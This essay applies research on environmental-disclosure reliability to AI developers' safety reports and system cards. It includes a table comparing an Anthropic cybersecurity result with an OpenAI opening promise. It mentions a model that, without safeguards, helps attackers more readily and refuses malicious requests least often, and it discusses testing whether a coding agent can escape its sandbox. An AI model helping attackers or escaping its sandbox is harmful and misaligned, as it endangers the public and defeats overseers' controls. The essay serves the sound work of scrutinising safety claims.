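Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) provide the best evidence that disclosure can reflect real performance. In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, they scored the voluntary disclosures of 191 companies in the five most polluting US industries and found that companies with better environmental performance disclosed more. Rotman School of Management's *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most* (2007) distinguishes "hard" information, such as a comparison of the company's performance with industry averages, from "soft" claims that are difficult to verify, such as having an environmental policy. Companies that disclosed because of bad publicity tended to make more soft claims.

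A 2002 study by Patten, also of US companies, found the opposite, that those with worse environmental performance disclosed more (cited in Jorgensen and Soderstrom, 2007). Both patterns are plausible, since a company may disclose more either to show good results or to explain bad ones. *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, a review of this research, notes that inconsistent measures of performance are thought to explain the conflicting findings.

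The studies also measure disclosure differently. Clarkson and colleagues used a new index to score only the disclosures that companies were free to withhold. Marquis and Toffel assessed whether disclosures were representative, so a company could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The safest conclusion is that the amount a company discloses is a poor guide to its performance, and that hard, checkable information is a better one.

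Even that conclusion may not carry over fully to AI. A chemical company that exaggerated in its own report risked contradiction by official figures on its toxic emissions, but there are no comparable figures on how well an AI developer's safeguards work. Outsiders can check a developer's claims only if they can use the model, inspect the system or see the records, and many important claims concern models that the public can't use.

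A reader can judge how checkable a report is by noting next to each claim what evidence would prove it false and who could get that evidence. A claim should count for little if no evidence could prove it false or if only the company could get that evidence. A company can still make a report look checkable by making specific claims about minor matters and vague ones about everything else, so it helps to start with the claims that matter most.

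A missing claim isn't always a bad sign either. Cepêda and colleagues describe "brownwashing", in which companies with strong performance say little about it, perhaps to avoid scrutiny or keep expectations low. A careful AI developer with a cautious legal department could easily do the same.

### What an outside check covers

Einwiller and Carroll compared 49 reports that had outside assurance (a check by an independent auditor) with 21 that did not. Bad news took up 1.0% of the assured reports and 0.6% of the others, a difference of about a third of a page in an 85-page report. The difference was barely significant, and companies that are comfortable with bad news may be more willing to hire an auditor.

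An auditor's statement supports only the claims the auditor checked. A company could hire a respected firm to confirm its electricity consumption, then print "independently assured" on the cover of a report that is mostly about something else. A reader should find out which claims were checked, what evidence the auditor saw, and whether the company could block or edit the findings. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports include this information, which is one reason they are more useful than a seal of approval.

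### Two passages from system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives fairly specific cybersecurity results. Without its production safeguards, the model helped most often with benign and dual-use tasks and refused malicious requests least often. By contrast, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max opens with a general promise of "comprehensive safety measures."

| Signal | Anthropic's test results | OpenAI's opening promise |
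|---|---|---|
| Quantities with a denominator | Rates, so a reader can look for the number of requests | None |
| Coverage of the biggest harms | One kind of misuse | Implies full coverage without defining it |
| Unfavourable results | The lowest refusal rate for malicious requests | None |
| Threshold fixed in advance | None, only a ranking against other models | None |
| Comparison with earlier promises | None | None |
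| Named person responsible | None | None |
| Decision changed by a finding | None | None |
| Claims an outsider could check | Partly | The measures, but not whether they are "comprehensive" |
| Outside verification | None | None |

Anthropic's passage has only a few of the signals, but a reader still learns from it that, without its extra safeguards, the model would help an attacker more readily than the other models compared. Much therefore depends on those safeguards, so the reader knows to look next for tests of how well they work.

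Readers also learn more from the two results together than from either alone. A model that agreed to everything would rank first for helpfulness and last for refusals, so both results may have the same cause. If Anthropic had published only the helpfulness result, the passage would still have been accurate, but it would have read as simple good news.

To check the results properly, outsiders would need the same requests and a version of the model without the production safeguards, which Anthropic's tests left out. They can send similar requests to the public model, but they would normally encounter those safeguards.

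A reader learns from OpenAI's sentence that OpenAI thinks well of its own safety measures, which they could have guessed. But judging the whole card by its first lines would be unfair, and comparing an introduction with a set of test results doesn't show which company is more careful. A reader can learn more by skipping ahead to the measures themselves, one of which is running the coding agent in a sandbox.

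A substantive passage about that sandbox would state what it blocks by default, how many times testers tried to get the agent out, and how often they succeeded. It would also give the escape rate at which OpenAI would have delayed the release, and show that the company chose that rate before testing began. These details would take perhaps three sentences, and a company that had never tested its sandbox could not provide them without lying.
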